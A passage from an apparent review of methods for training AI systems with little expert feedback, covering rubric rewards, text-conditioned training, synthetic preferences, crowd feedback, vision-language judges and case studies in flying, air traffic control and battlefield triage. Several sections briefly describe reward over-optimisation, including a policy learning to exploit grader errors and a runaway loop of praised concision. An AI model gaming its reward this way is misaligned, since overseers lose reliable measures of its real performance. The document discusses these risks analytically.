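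That estimate assumes controllers would supply the same kind of information as the language models did. The models wrote at length and did not tire, and their repeated scores for the same story varied by only four or five points. The study covered two tasks and ran each method once or twice, though the differences between methods were mostly larger than those between runs. Neither task involved a series of decisions in a changing situation.

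### Why written reasons can help

In the story task, Ye and Benton also trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, with as many samples as the largest fine-tuning budget. Training against it began to over-optimise within 200 steps in every round, including after each update. In another test, they hid the score and kept only the written feedback. That reward model did as well as one given both, and recovered about 80% of the gap with far fewer samples.

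A score leaves out most of what the expert noticed. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers, one correct but repetitive, the other concise but full of typos. Both might score 0.8, although they need opposite corrections. A score also carries little information. If repeated scores vary by four or five points and the true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each score carries about 2.5 bits, while a comparison carries at most one.

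Experts can also use written reasons to identify specific errors, as the assessors did in their comments in the air traffic control trial. A language model can use such comments because it already encodes some of what the words mean.

However, the score-only model differed from the others in two ways. It had less information from the expert, and it produced a score directly instead of writing out an assessment first. Writing an assessment first might make a grader more robust even without the extra information, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

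### Training on the text itself

Developers can also train the policy on written feedback without a reward model. In text-conditioned training, they place the feedback in front of the task, and the model learns to produce the answer that received it. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns what kind of answer gets a poor review. When the system is in use, they put a favourable review in front of each task.

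In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) tested text-conditioned training with five short labels, from "Excellent" to "Horrible". On a task of summarising online posts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to those from ordinary reward-model training half the time, so by this measure the methods performed equally well. Text-conditioned training used 19,000 prompts, while reward-model training used 116,000. It did not reduce the number of expert judgements needed, because the labels came from a reward model already trained on human comparisons, which scored 96 summaries for every prompt.

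A similar method that replaced the five words with arbitrary symbols won only 36% of comparisons with ordinary training. Both methods sorted summaries into five grades using the same reward model, so the result suggests that familiar words help a model learn. When the feedback was instead longer, free-form comments written by a language model, the trained policy was no better than the one it started from.

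A year later Luo and colleagues did get free-form feedback to work, on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 27.0% to 38.7%, while GRPO training on scores from the same judge reached 38.4%. The model had clearly learned what the reviews meant, since on one test it answered 68.5% of questions correctly after a favourable review and 17.1% after a very unfavourable one. Accuracy was 32.8% with casual comments of the kind an ordinary user might write, compared with 35.3% with comments in the style of a professional reviewer.

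The two studies used different tasks, models and sources of feedback, so the reason for the change is unclear. The later result also shows only that text can match scores when feedback is plentiful. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, wrote all the reviews, one for each of the 8,192 answers in every round of data collection. At ten minutes a review, a human expert would need more than 1,300 hours for one round.

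Runaway behaviour can still occur without a reward model. When the favourable reviews praised answers for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, which earned more praise for concision, and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues had to filter out reviews that mentioned length.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric preserves some of an expert's reasons in a form that a language model can apply to any number of outputs. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each criterion a weight w and had a language model decide whether the answer met it, with c equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. The reward was

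(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … ).

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric for the air traffic assistant might treat assured separation as essential, the agreed exit level as important and a small number of instructions as optional. A plan that met the last two but did not assure separation would still earn (0.7 + 0.3)/2.0, or half the full reward, even though no controller would accept it. The researchers also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights.

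One of their experiments compared sources of feedback for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model was trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, the set of health conversations described earlier, and tested on another 1,000.

| Training signal | Score on the test conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
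| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using either a reference answer or a rubric improved on the plain rating by about eight points, and using a rubric based on a reference answer improved on it by twelve. Rubrics written by people did no better than those a language model derived from reference answers. If writing a good answer is quicker than writing a rubric, an expert might therefore save time by writing the answer and letting a model derive the rubric from it.

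The HealthBench scores are weaker evidence than they look because the same language model, GPT-4o mini, graded answers during training and in the final test of the main experiments. The test could therefore miss grading errors that the policy had learned to exploit. Rubric training improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% in those experiments. On a multiple-choice science test, a more independent check, it improved accuracy by up to 7% relative to plain ratings.

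Those rubrics were also specific to each prompt, with 7 to 20 criteria each. A single generic rubric did worse because it missed what each question required. Writing a rubric for every prompt is difficult for a service with few experts. If a controller took 15 minutes to write criteria for one traffic situation, 3,500 situations would take 875 hours.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used much less expert time, and their experts were people. At Vanguard, an investment company, experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries from 0 to 2 and explained each grade. The researchers turned the explanations into one rubric with four criteria, including whether a rewrite kept the meaning and the important names. Before training, they checked that a language model using the rubric ranked good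 and bad rewrites in the order the experts preferred.

Part of the benefit came from giving partial credit. In GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If each answer has a 10% chance of passing, all eight answers in a group fail with probability 0.9^8, or 43%, and a pass-or-fail reward scores them all the same. A finer scale can still give a near miss a higher reward than an answer that is far off. In the experiment, rewards differed within 44% of groups under the combined reward, compared with 6.5% under the pass-or-fail reward. Two measures of whether a search placed the right documents in the top three improved by up to 6% and 6.7%.

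This comparison doesn't isolate the experts' contribution. The combined reward also included an automatic score for how well each query retrieved passages containing the known answer, and that score gave partial credit too. The training questions came from a public general-knowledge set, so they hardly tested the experts' financial knowledge. The procedure would still fit the controllers' budget, since 100 written assessments at ten minutes each take about 17 hours.

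Where software can check part of a task, a rubric can cover the rest. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work where mixing checkable questions with rubric-graded open questions gave better results than using either alone. For the air traffic assistant, a program could measure the distances between aircraft while a rubric covered the quality of the plan. But the rubric would cover only the faults the controllers had noticed in the plans they assessed, so a policy could satisfy every criterion and still develop a new fault.

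### Synthetic preference data

A developer with few comparisons can also generate artificial ones, usually by having one language model write more answers and another judge them. This takes a lot of computing and replaces the expert's judgement with a model's. The LENS method in *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) writes no new text and instead works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each answer.

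A small network learns to compress and reconstruct the embedding of each judged answer. The program then adds a little random noise to the compressed version and expands it, which produces the embedding of a slightly different, imaginary answer. It trains the reward model on both the real and the imaginary pairs, on the assumption that variants of a preferred answer are still better than variants of a rejected one.

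Starting from 1,000 real comparisons, this method produced better reward models than generating text did. It was also 18 times as fast and used a generator about 16,000 times smaller. These savings are in computing, and 1,000 comparisons are still more than the controllers have time to make.

Tao and colleagues proved that the order of preference stays the same if the noise and the reconstruction error are small and the original gap in quality is large. The assumption is therefore least safe when the options are close in quality. Small changes can also matter a great deal in air traffic control, where slightly altering a plan that keeps two aircraft just far enough apart may bring them too close together.

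The experiments used the reward models to pick the best of 16 answers. This optimises against a reward model much less than thousands of training steps would, so the results don't show how soon a policy would over-optimise. The imaginary answers also stay close to real ones that somebody has judged. If the controllers never compared two plans for handling a radio failure, the enlarged dataset won't contain such a comparison either.

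## Experiments on filling the gap with other data

Developers can also supplement expert data with a model's earlier training, the learner's own practice, records of poor work, feedback from non-experts and judgements by other models. Each has reduced the need for expert data in experiments, but each depends on conditions that operational work often doesn't meet.

### Prior training

If a pretrained model can already do most of a task, expert examples only have to show it which of its abilities to use. A language model trained on many radio call transcripts might need only a few of the service's sessions to phrase its suggestions the way the controllers would.

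In their 2023 paper on the language model LIMA, Zhou and colleagues argued that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training that makes it answer as people want, mainly teaches it which format to use. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Supporters showed that developers can adapt a model to complex tasks with few examples, by changing few of its parameters, or by steering it while in use. Critics replied that on many tasks a model reaches its best performance only after much more training. The paper measures an adaptation by the length of the computer program that produces it. Programs of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

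That is tiny compared with a large language model but large compared with the air traffic service's data. Even if each of the 10,000 recorded decisions had eight equally likely options, the record would contain only 30,000 bits about the controllers' choices. So a minor change to the model can require more information than a few experts have recorded. A shorter program may exist, though, and general data could supply part of it, so 50 sessions might still be enough.

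In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They isolated the changes that affect only the last step, in which the model selects its next word or part of a word, and compared models that had only these changes with fully aligned ones. These shallow changes accounted for a significant part of alignment, especially in avoiding unsafe or toxic answers, but not all of it. By analogy, a few sessions might teach the assistant how to word an instruction but not when to give it.

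Training a reward model on earlier tasks can also reduce the feedback it needs on a new one. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on comparisons from ten robot tasks, such as opening windows, before asking for any comparisons on a new task. They used meta-learning, which looks for initial settings that can be adapted to a new task with a few adjustments on a handful of comparisons. Whenever new comparisons arrived, the program reset the model to those settings and adapted it again to all the comparisons collected so far for the new task, which worked better than continuing from the latest version.

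In simulation, the method achieved near-perfect success on almost all of six new tasks, using a twentieth of the comparisons that an earlier method had needed. The earlier method had used up to 50,000 on some tasks, so a twentieth could still mean 2,500, about three times what the two controllers could make in 40 hours. In these tests, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons, and those for the earlier tasks also came from known scores.

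The method assumes that the old and new tasks involve the same kinds of situations and actions and differ mainly in what counts as success. Other sectors of the same airspace might meet that condition, but someone would need to have already collected comparisons there. If the new task requires something that none of the earlier tasks involved, training on them doesn't give the reward model a useful starting point and may give it a misleading initial preference.

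### Practice from one demonstration

A learner can also start from a single demonstration and improve by trial and error, as long as something tells it which attempts succeeded. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained two real robot arms in this way. Earlier methods had relied on a person to watch the robot and take over when it got into trouble. Their method, AutoSERL, replaces that person with three rules based on the demonstration:

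- If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the current stretch of the demonstrated path, a motion planner moves it back to the nearest point, unless that would mean going backwards along the path.
- If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 time steps near the object, the planner moves it to a safe point and replays the part of the demonstration that brings it into contact with the object.
- Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program turns off all further help.

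The table shows how many of 50 test attempts succeeded with all help turned off. SERL, the method that AutoSERL builds on, started from 20 demonstrations and trained for as long as AutoSERL. Behaviour cloning had 20 demonstrations for the two plugs, ten for the hanging tasks and one for the drawer. The last column shows how long training with a human supervisor took to reach 50 out of 50, also starting from 20 demonstrations.

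| Task | Training time (minutes) | AutoSERL | SERL | Behaviour cloning | Time with a human supervisor (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Insert a power plug | 8 | 50 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 | 50 | 0 | 37 | 48 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 | 50 | 6 | 38 | 60 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Pull open a drawer | 45 | 50 | 0 | 35 | 45 |

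Practice also allowed the robot to outperform its teacher. One demonstration of inserting the power plug took 99 steps, and the policy trained from it took 54. Cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstration, so it would not have favored a shorter route.

However, only the interventions were automatic. People supplied the success signal by marking attempts as successes or failures. Almost anyone can judge whether a plug is fully in its socket. In air traffic control, software can check the distances between aircraft, but the programs in the trial by Carvell and colleagues passed that check and failed the assessor's. If a controller had to judge each practice session and a session lasted half an hour, the 40 hours would cover only 80 sessions.

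The test conditions in the main experiments were also narrow. The objects always started in the same positions, with the gripper or hook only 10 to 20 cm from its target. When Liu and colleagues varied the power plug's starting position by up to 3 cm in each direction, AutoSERL still learned more reliably than SERL.

They expect the method to fail on tasks that can go wrong in many different ways, because one demonstration shows only one way to recover. In tests on the two plugs, the guidance without the recovery rule did worse than SERL, possibly because it steered the robot into positions where it got stuck. An air traffic emergency can develop in many ways, and returning to the path of one recorded session would seldom be the right response.

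### Records of poor work

Poor performance is much easier to collect than expert performance. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used it to prepare a reward model before anyone gave feedback:

1. A policy that acts at random produces 50,000 recorded moments of poor behaviour.
2. The program gives every moment the lowest possible score and trains the reward model on these labels.
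3. The learner practises briefly, starting from the same data, so that its behaviour changes before a person sees it.
4. A teacher compares clips of the new behaviour, and training continues as usual. The program also rescores the old data as the reward model improves.

Step 3 keeps the teacher from spending time on clips that resemble the random behaviour already labelled as bad. In tests, the method worked best with both the early labels and the practice.

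The researchers added this preparation to four existing methods on nine simulated robot tasks. It significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations, and never made either significantly worse. With one of the methods and 48 comparisons, the average final score for swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart rose from 226 to 534. The original methods had the same poor data, so the gain came from how the preparation used it.

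Muslimani and Taylor also tested the method with 16 people, who made 40 or 48 comparisons per training run on two pole-balancing tasks. The preparation significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning on both. The researchers surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. Hejna and Sadigh's study was one of these and used four people. But anyone can tell, after a short explanation, whether a pole is balanced, so neither study shows how the methods work with scarce experts.

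The method fails if the data labelled as poor are good. When the researchers gave the lowest score to the actions of a fully trained policy, the reward model learned to penalise good behaviour. The data must therefore be poor almost throughout. Random behaviour usually meets this condition, unlike professional work. If a trainee controller fails an exercise because of four bad instructions out of 200, giving the whole session the lowest score would mislabel the other 196. To use the record safely, the service would need an expert to find the four bad instructions, which would take up the expert time it was trying to save.

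### Feedback from non-experts

Several less reliable people may together give better feedback than any one of them, particularly if the learner can work out whom to trust. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had trainers mark the learner's actions as right or wrong. A trainer's reliability, C, is the chance that a mark is correct. If a trainer has marked an action right Δ more times than wrong, the method multiplies the weight of that action by

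(C / (1 − C))^Δ.

One "right" from a trainer with a reliability of 0.9 multiplies the weight by 9, while one from a trainer with 0.6 multiplies it by only 1.5. A trainer with a reliability of 0.3 is wrong more often than right, so that trainer's "right" counts against the action. If an action starts with a 50% chance of being right, and the trainer with 0.9 marks it wrong while three others, with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, mark it right, its chance of being right falls to 22%.

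The learner starts without values for these reliabilities. It estimates which actions are best from its own practice and all the marks, then estimates each trainer's reliability from how often that trainer's marks agree with those estimates. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In a small maze game, this worked well across a wide range of true reliabilities. Assuming a fixed reliability of 0.8 worked badly when the true value was different.

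The researchers then applied the method to insulin dosing, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted in place of some preclinical trials. Four simulated trainers, with the same reliabilities as in the example above, marked some of the learner's decisions. The table shows the share of training time that each virtual patient's blood glucose was in the target range.

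| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random decisions | Feedback on uncertain decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, and choosing uncertain decisions for feedback added five to eight percentage points. The results don't show how much the reliability estimates contributed, because both kinds of feedback used them. The learner also received a separate reward from the simulator, which helped it tell good trainers from bad ones.

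Simulated trainers also make mistakes independently, whereas real non-experts often share a misconception. A method that estimates reliability partly from agreement can then count that misconception as knowledge. Reliability can also vary by situation, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman assumed in their study of specialised teachers, but this method gives each trainer a single estimate. A trainer who is right in 95% of routine cases and 20% of emergencies would still have an overall reliability of about 94% if emergencies made up 1% of the questions.

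People who cannot demonstrate a task can give a learner more information by correcting its actions than by marking them right or wrong. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a model on corrections such as "more to the left", then used it to adjust a learner's actions during practice. In simulated navigation with a four-legged robot, 350 to 500 corrections were enough to get the learner started, compared with almost ten times as many right-or-wrong marks and only 50 to 100 demonstrations. A program gave the feedback in most of the experiments, but the researchers also gave 500 corrections themselves in less than 40 minutes and used the resulting policy to steer a real robot through obstacle courses.

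The same kind of feedback helped an existing policy adapt to small changes. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, the policy's success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels raised it to 82%. But the method failed in a building very different from the training environments. There the policy succeeded 68% of the time without correction, and 65% or 61% with it, depending on how large a correction the researchers allowed. A planning program that could change the robot's direction freely reached 93%. Better actions were therefore available, but the feedback model had not learned them.

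### Judgements by vision-language models

A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, can judge recorded attempts without an expert. *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one to make failed attempts at surgical tasks useful for training. If a robot grasps and lifts a needle and then drops it, a pass-or-fail reward gives the attempt the same score as one that never touched the needle.

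The researchers first wrote an ordered list of phases for each task, such as approach, grasp, lift and success, with a visual description of each. Training then worked as follows:

1. Software turns each recorded attempt into a storyboard of seven images.
2. The model, GPT-5.4, names the furthest phase that the robot reached, when it first reached it, and how confident the model is in that answer.
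3. The program discards answers that are uncertain or show no progress. For the rest, it gives more credit to later phases and assigns the credit to actions within ten steps of the estimated time.
4. The learner trains on these records along with its own new attempts, which still receive only the ordinary success reward.

GPT-5.4 judged every recording before training began, and its judgments stayed fixed, unlike those of the reward models that developers update with written expert feedback. The table shows the average success rate across five simulated tasks: picking up a block, picking up a needle, moving a peg, inserting a shunt and pulling gauze.

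| Feedback | Average success |
|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 12.3% |
| One rating per attempt | 27.9% |
| Comparisons between attempts | 35.0% |
| Score for how well images match a description | 52.1% |
| Phase and time from GPT-5.4 | 75.2% |
| True phases from the simulator | 88.6% |

When both trained for longer and used the same learning procedure, the gap between the method and the image-matching score narrowed to 8.8 points (84.8% against 76.0%). In another test, success was 76.8% when GPT-5.4 gave a single rating and 84.2% when it gave the phase and time. Shunt insertion accounted for more than half of that difference, improving by 20 points compared with 3 to 5 on the other tasks.

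The researchers also tested GPT-5.4's judgements on videos of a real robot with a surgical instrument picking up blocks and needles and moving pegs, but they trained a policy only for block picking. After training on 97 judged recordings and 100 steps of its own practice, the policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 11 when the feedback was a score for every video frame and six when the program spread the credit evenly over the whole attempt. With only 20 trials, the true success rate of the policy that succeeded 18 times could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%.

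As a judge, GPT-5.4 named the correct phase in only 33% to 58% of simulated attempts, depending on the task, and came within one phase in 73% to 91%. The policies could still improve because an answer that is off by one phase gives nearly the right amount of credit. Judging whether two aircraft will stay safely apart allows much less error, because a slightly wrong answer can mean approving an unsafe plan.

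Judging all 960 simulated recordings cost about $7.20, whereas a surgeon who took three minutes for each would need 48 hours. But the quality of the recordings also mattered. The best ones came from a policy trained with a detailed reward based on the simulator's internal data. In a separate comparison, policies that learned from these recordings averaged 84.8% success, while those that learned from random attempts averaged 33.7%. Liuchen and colleagues point out that a more accurate judge could not make up for behaviour missing from the recordings.

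The method also needs milestones that are visible on camera. GPT-5.4 had the most trouble naming the exact phase in shunt insertion, where the final position is largely hidden. In an operation, damage to tissue beneath the surface could also be hard to see, so a surgeon might reject an attempt that passed through every visible phase in the right order.

### Local rules and rare cases

Most of these substitutes come from outside the expert's workplace, so they are best at supplying knowledge that many tasks share. An operational service may need its experts mainly for what is specific to its own work, such as the altitude two air traffic sectors have agreed on for flights leaving one and entering the other. If that altitude is 28,000 feet for flights to a certain airport, and similar flights elsewhere usually cross at 30,000, an assistant with good general knowledge might suggest 30,000. That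 would look reasonable and keep the aircraft apart, but it would break the agreement.

Adding more substitutes might not expose the error. A simulator without the agreement would let the assistant practise crossing at the wrong level. A language model acting as judge would probably approve, because it has learned from much the same general data. Controllers from other units could make the same mistake. Suppose three of them, each with an estimated reliability of 0.8, preferred 30,000 feet, and a local controller with an estimated reliability of 0.9 preferred 28,000. The weighting used by Erskine and colleagues would then favour the wrong level by about seven to one.

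An average score would hardly show the error either. If such flights accounted for 1% of decisions, an assistant that got all of them wrong could still agree with the controllers 99% of the time.

The service could find some of these local rules by having a general model choose an instruction for each of the 10,000 recorded decisions, then showing the controllers the cases where the model confidently chose a different instruction from theirs. If that happened in 5% of decisions, reviewing all 500 cases at 90 seconds each would take 12.5 hours. Some would be matters of taste or mistakes by the controllers, but others would reveal agreements nobody had written down for the developers.

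This would not find rules for situations that never occurred in the 50 sessions. For a radio failure during a military exercise, for example, the controllers would have to describe what they would do, and the developers would have to add the situation to the simulator before the assistant could practise it.

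## Case reports from flying, air traffic control, battlefield triage and surgery

In most of the experiments so far, a program or a language model played the expert. Other projects have worked with real pilots, air traffic instructors, military medics and surgeons. Each report describes one system in one setting, so its results are harder to generalise than those of a controlled experiment. But the reports show what the experts spent their time on and how close each system came to live work.

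### Flying: one demonstration on a new aircraft

Aircraft designers ask highly skilled pilots to fly a new design in a simulator to find out how agile it is. Such pilots are few and in demand, and the tests have to cover many speeds and altitudes. In *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024) tried to build a policy that could stand in for the pilot. The team came from Istanbul Technical University and Turkish Aerospace Industries, which supplied recordings of pilots flying one of its designs. The policy had to learn two aerobatic manoeuvres: the split-S, a half-roll followed by a downward half-loop, and the chandelle, a steep climbing turn that reverses the aircraft's direction.

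There were too few recordings for behaviour cloning, and the researchers assumed that they could not run thousands of practice flights on the company's own aircraft model, so they began with an openly available simulation of another aircraft, the F-16. They extracted the original aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw rates and had an automatic controller reproduce them in the F-16, because the pilot's stick movements would have produced a different manoeuvre there. The controller flew 56 simulations at various speeds and altitudes, which gave 39,480 recorded moments.

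A neural network then learned to predict the control inputs from the previous 50 moments. Like the cloned kart driver, it could not recover once it had drifted off course. The researchers corrected this with C-DAgger, their variant of DAgger. The learner flies while its roll, pitch and yaw rates stay within a set margin of the pilot's, and the automatic controller takes over when any of them drifts further. The margin is the widest that keeps the aircraft stable. In standard DAgger the expert labels everything, but C-DAgger also adds the learner's own actions to the training data whenever it is within the margin. No pilot took part in this loop, so the corrections required no expert time.

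In the second step, the researchers adapted the policy to the company's aircraft. They froze about 90% of the network's parameters, which they assumed captured how aircraft behave in general, and retrained the rest on a single pilot demonstration of 669 moments.

The table gives the error at each stage as the mean squared difference between the policy's rotation rates and the pilot's, in rad²/s². Brackets show the equivalent typical error in degrees per second.

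| Stage | Aircraft | Split-S | Chandelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | F-16 | 0.154 (22) | 0.015 (7) |
| First round of C-DAgger | F-16 | 0.015 (7) | 0.020 (8) |
| Second round of C-DAgger | F-16 | 0.011 (6) | 0.005 (4) |
| Transfer with one demonstration | Company's design | 0.005 (4) | 0.023 (9) |
| Adaptation by trial and error | Heavier version of the design | No figure | No figure |

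After two rounds of correction, the error was about a fourteenth of the clone's on the split-S and about a third of it on the chandelle. The first round increased the average error on the chandelle by about 30%, although Sever and colleagues write that every round reduced the errors.

The transfer worked better for the split-S than for the chandelle, where the error was more than four times that of the final F-16 policy. The test also used the same speed and altitude as the demonstration, so it is unknown whether the policy could still fly the manoeuvres across the range of conditions it had practised in the F-16. Because the study didn't train a network on the single demonstration alone, it is unclear how much the F-16 practice contributed.

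The third step dealt with changes to the design. When the researchers made the company's aircraft heavier, the transferred policy began both manoeuvres smoothly and then failed to complete them. They did not ask a pilot for a new demonstration. They kept the policy fixed and trained a second one by trial and error to add small corrections, scaled down to a tenth of its output. For each moment of length Δt, this second policy earned

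reward = Δt × (1 − the sum of the deviations from the pilot's three rates).

If the deviations added up to 0.2 radians per second, the policy earned 80% of the credit for that moment. A large deviation ended the flight, so the policy earned no further credit. After one to two hours of training, the combined policy completed both manoeuvres. The evidence for this step is plotted flight paths, with no error figures.

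The reward also limits what a designer can learn from the third step. The policy earns reward for rotating the heavier aircraft exactly as a pilot rotated the lighter one, but a real pilot might fly the heavier aircraft differently. A designer would still need to ask a pilot how agile the new version could be when flown well.

The study was done entirely in simulation, where the researchers also intend to use the policy, so a mistake would waste a test but endanger nobody. The air traffic service would find the method hard to copy. Once the pilot's rotation rates are known, an ordinary flight-control program can calculate the control movements at any speed or altitude. No comparable program can adapt an air traffic instruction to new traffic, because a heading that separated two aircraft in a recorded session could create a conflict if a third were nearby.

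### Air traffic control: experts as examiners

In Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, experts have spent much of their time judging programs. The two programs that failed their examination in January 2025 came from this project. Carvell and colleagues describe how the team built the examination and why they did not rely on a numerical score.

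Researchers have worked on automating air traffic controllers' decisions for more than fifty years, yet no such system is in operation. Carvell and colleagues attribute much of this to researchers simplifying the task until their methods could handle it. A good score then shows only that a program can do the simplified task. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from earlier work. Some programs could change only an aircraft's speed, and many ignored altitude. One study had a realistic range of instructions, but its reward penalised only losses of separation. A policy trained on that reward could let two aircraft converge and turn one away at the last moment, which an instructor would consider very unsafe.

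How a controller achieves a result also matters. Three successive 10-degree turns have the same effect as one 30-degree turn, but they use more radio time and give the pilot more work. The team could penalize each instruction, but instructors also look for orderly methods and for plans that allow for later traffic, which are harder to express as numbers. Carvell and colleagues still want numerical measures and plan to develop them by checking them against the experts' verdicts.

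The team adapted the trainees' examination to test programs through a year-long series of workshops with working controllers and instructors, including 15 on which training objectives to keep. They kept four areas (safety, controlling, planning and coordination) and left out radio communication and human factors. Instructors grade each area on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor looks at the written evidence behind every grade below the top one, and a candidate must be satisfactory in all the areas to pass.

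The team then tested whether instructors would grade consistently. At least seven instructors independently assessed each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by programs. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, and Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both were far above the values from randomly shuffled scores. Instructors agreed about as closely when grading programs as when grading people. This level of agreement is useful, but two instructors could still grade the same run differently.

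Each run lasted about half an hour, so this check took at least 66 hours of watching. Examining three versions of the programs took four and a half hours of watching, plus time for the reports and the assessor's review. Most of the expert time therefore went into designing and checking the examination, and later programs can reuse that work. The two controllers in the invented example would need 19 of their 40 hours just to watch the same 19 runs, and with only two graders they would learn much less about consistency.

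The table shows the assessor's grades. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes.

| Program | Date of test | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk | January 2025 | None | All four areas |
| Hawk, revised | August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

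Falcon met the standard for coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a fixed constraint on its plans. It often failed to ensure safety, which is harder to express as a constraint.

Between the two tests, Hawk's developers used the examiners' comments to improve it. For example, the examiners found in the first test that Hawk made short-term plans and did not always consider the wider traffic picture. The developers changed its rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft ahead of time, and in the second test the examiners praised its forward planning. The assessments therefore served to teach the program as well as test it, with programmers making by hand the changes that a training algorithm would make to a learned policy.

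Some of the improvement may be specific to the test exercises. The August test appears to have used the same three exercises as the January test, and by then the developers had read detailed reports on Hawk's mistakes in them, although the programs had no access to the exercises during development. Testing on new exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over.

Learned policies in Project Bluebird are at an earlier stage. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues trained policies by trial and error, without expert demonstrations, to guide one aircraft to a given level or to keep two aircraft apart. Each policy chose from a few small adjustments, and software merged a quick series of them into a single instruction. In a route-following task, this approach performed about as well as a policy choosing among 37 actions. Even the full examination is far from live work, because it covers fictional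 airspace and the first course trainees take.

### Battlefield triage: a few numbers for each decision-maker

A medic with several casualties and limited supplies has to decide whom to treat first. Experienced medics can disagree on this without any of them being wrong, so a policy trained on their pooled decisions might not match what any of them would do. The In the Moment programme, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), therefore aims to build systems that decide as a particular trusted person would. DARPA (2022) asked for a score that measures how closely a system matches a person and predicts whether that person would trust it.

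The teams describe each person by a few attributes, such as the tendency to stay with a current patient when new ones arrive. Each person answers a set of test scenarios and gets a score for each attribute. A language model then chooses the action that best fits those scores.

This approach needs little data from each person because the language model has already learned a good deal about injuries and what it means to stay with a patient. The data only has to place the person on each scale. With six attributes and seven levels for each, there are 7^6, or 117,649, possible profiles. Identifying one takes about 17 bits, so 17 perfectly informative choices between two actions would be enough. Real answers are less informative, but even 100 would take far less time than recording enough of a medic's decisions to clone their behavior. However, the profile omits anything the attributes don't cover,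 such as a medic's unusual skill at spotting internal bleeding.

#### The triage dataset

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published 62 triage scenarios to test the idea. Each scenario offers several plausible actions that express a high or low level of an attribute. The six attributes were:

- following protocol (3 scenarios)
- fairness (6)
- avoiding risk (8)
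- continuing care for current patients (12)
- moral desert, or favouring patients who behaved well (12)
- utilitarianism, or doing the most good overall (21)

Interviews with triage experts helped the researchers choose the attributes. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the actions, and at least one other researcher checked each label. They deliberately made the labels obvious, so the test measures whether a model can follow a stated priority, not whether it makes good medical decisions.

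In one scenario from *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the more serious injuries. Without an alignment target, the language model treated the thief first. When its instructions called for a high level of moral desert, it treated the other person first and cited that person's moral merit. Many medics would consider this choice wrong. The method can match a person's priorities, but it provides no way to judge whether anyone should act on them.

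Hu and colleagues used no training data. They put a description of the target attribute into the model's instructions and asked for a decision. In a stronger version, they asked the model five times with the target description and five times with its opposite. An action gained a vote each time the model chose it under the target description and lost one each time the model chose it under the opposite.

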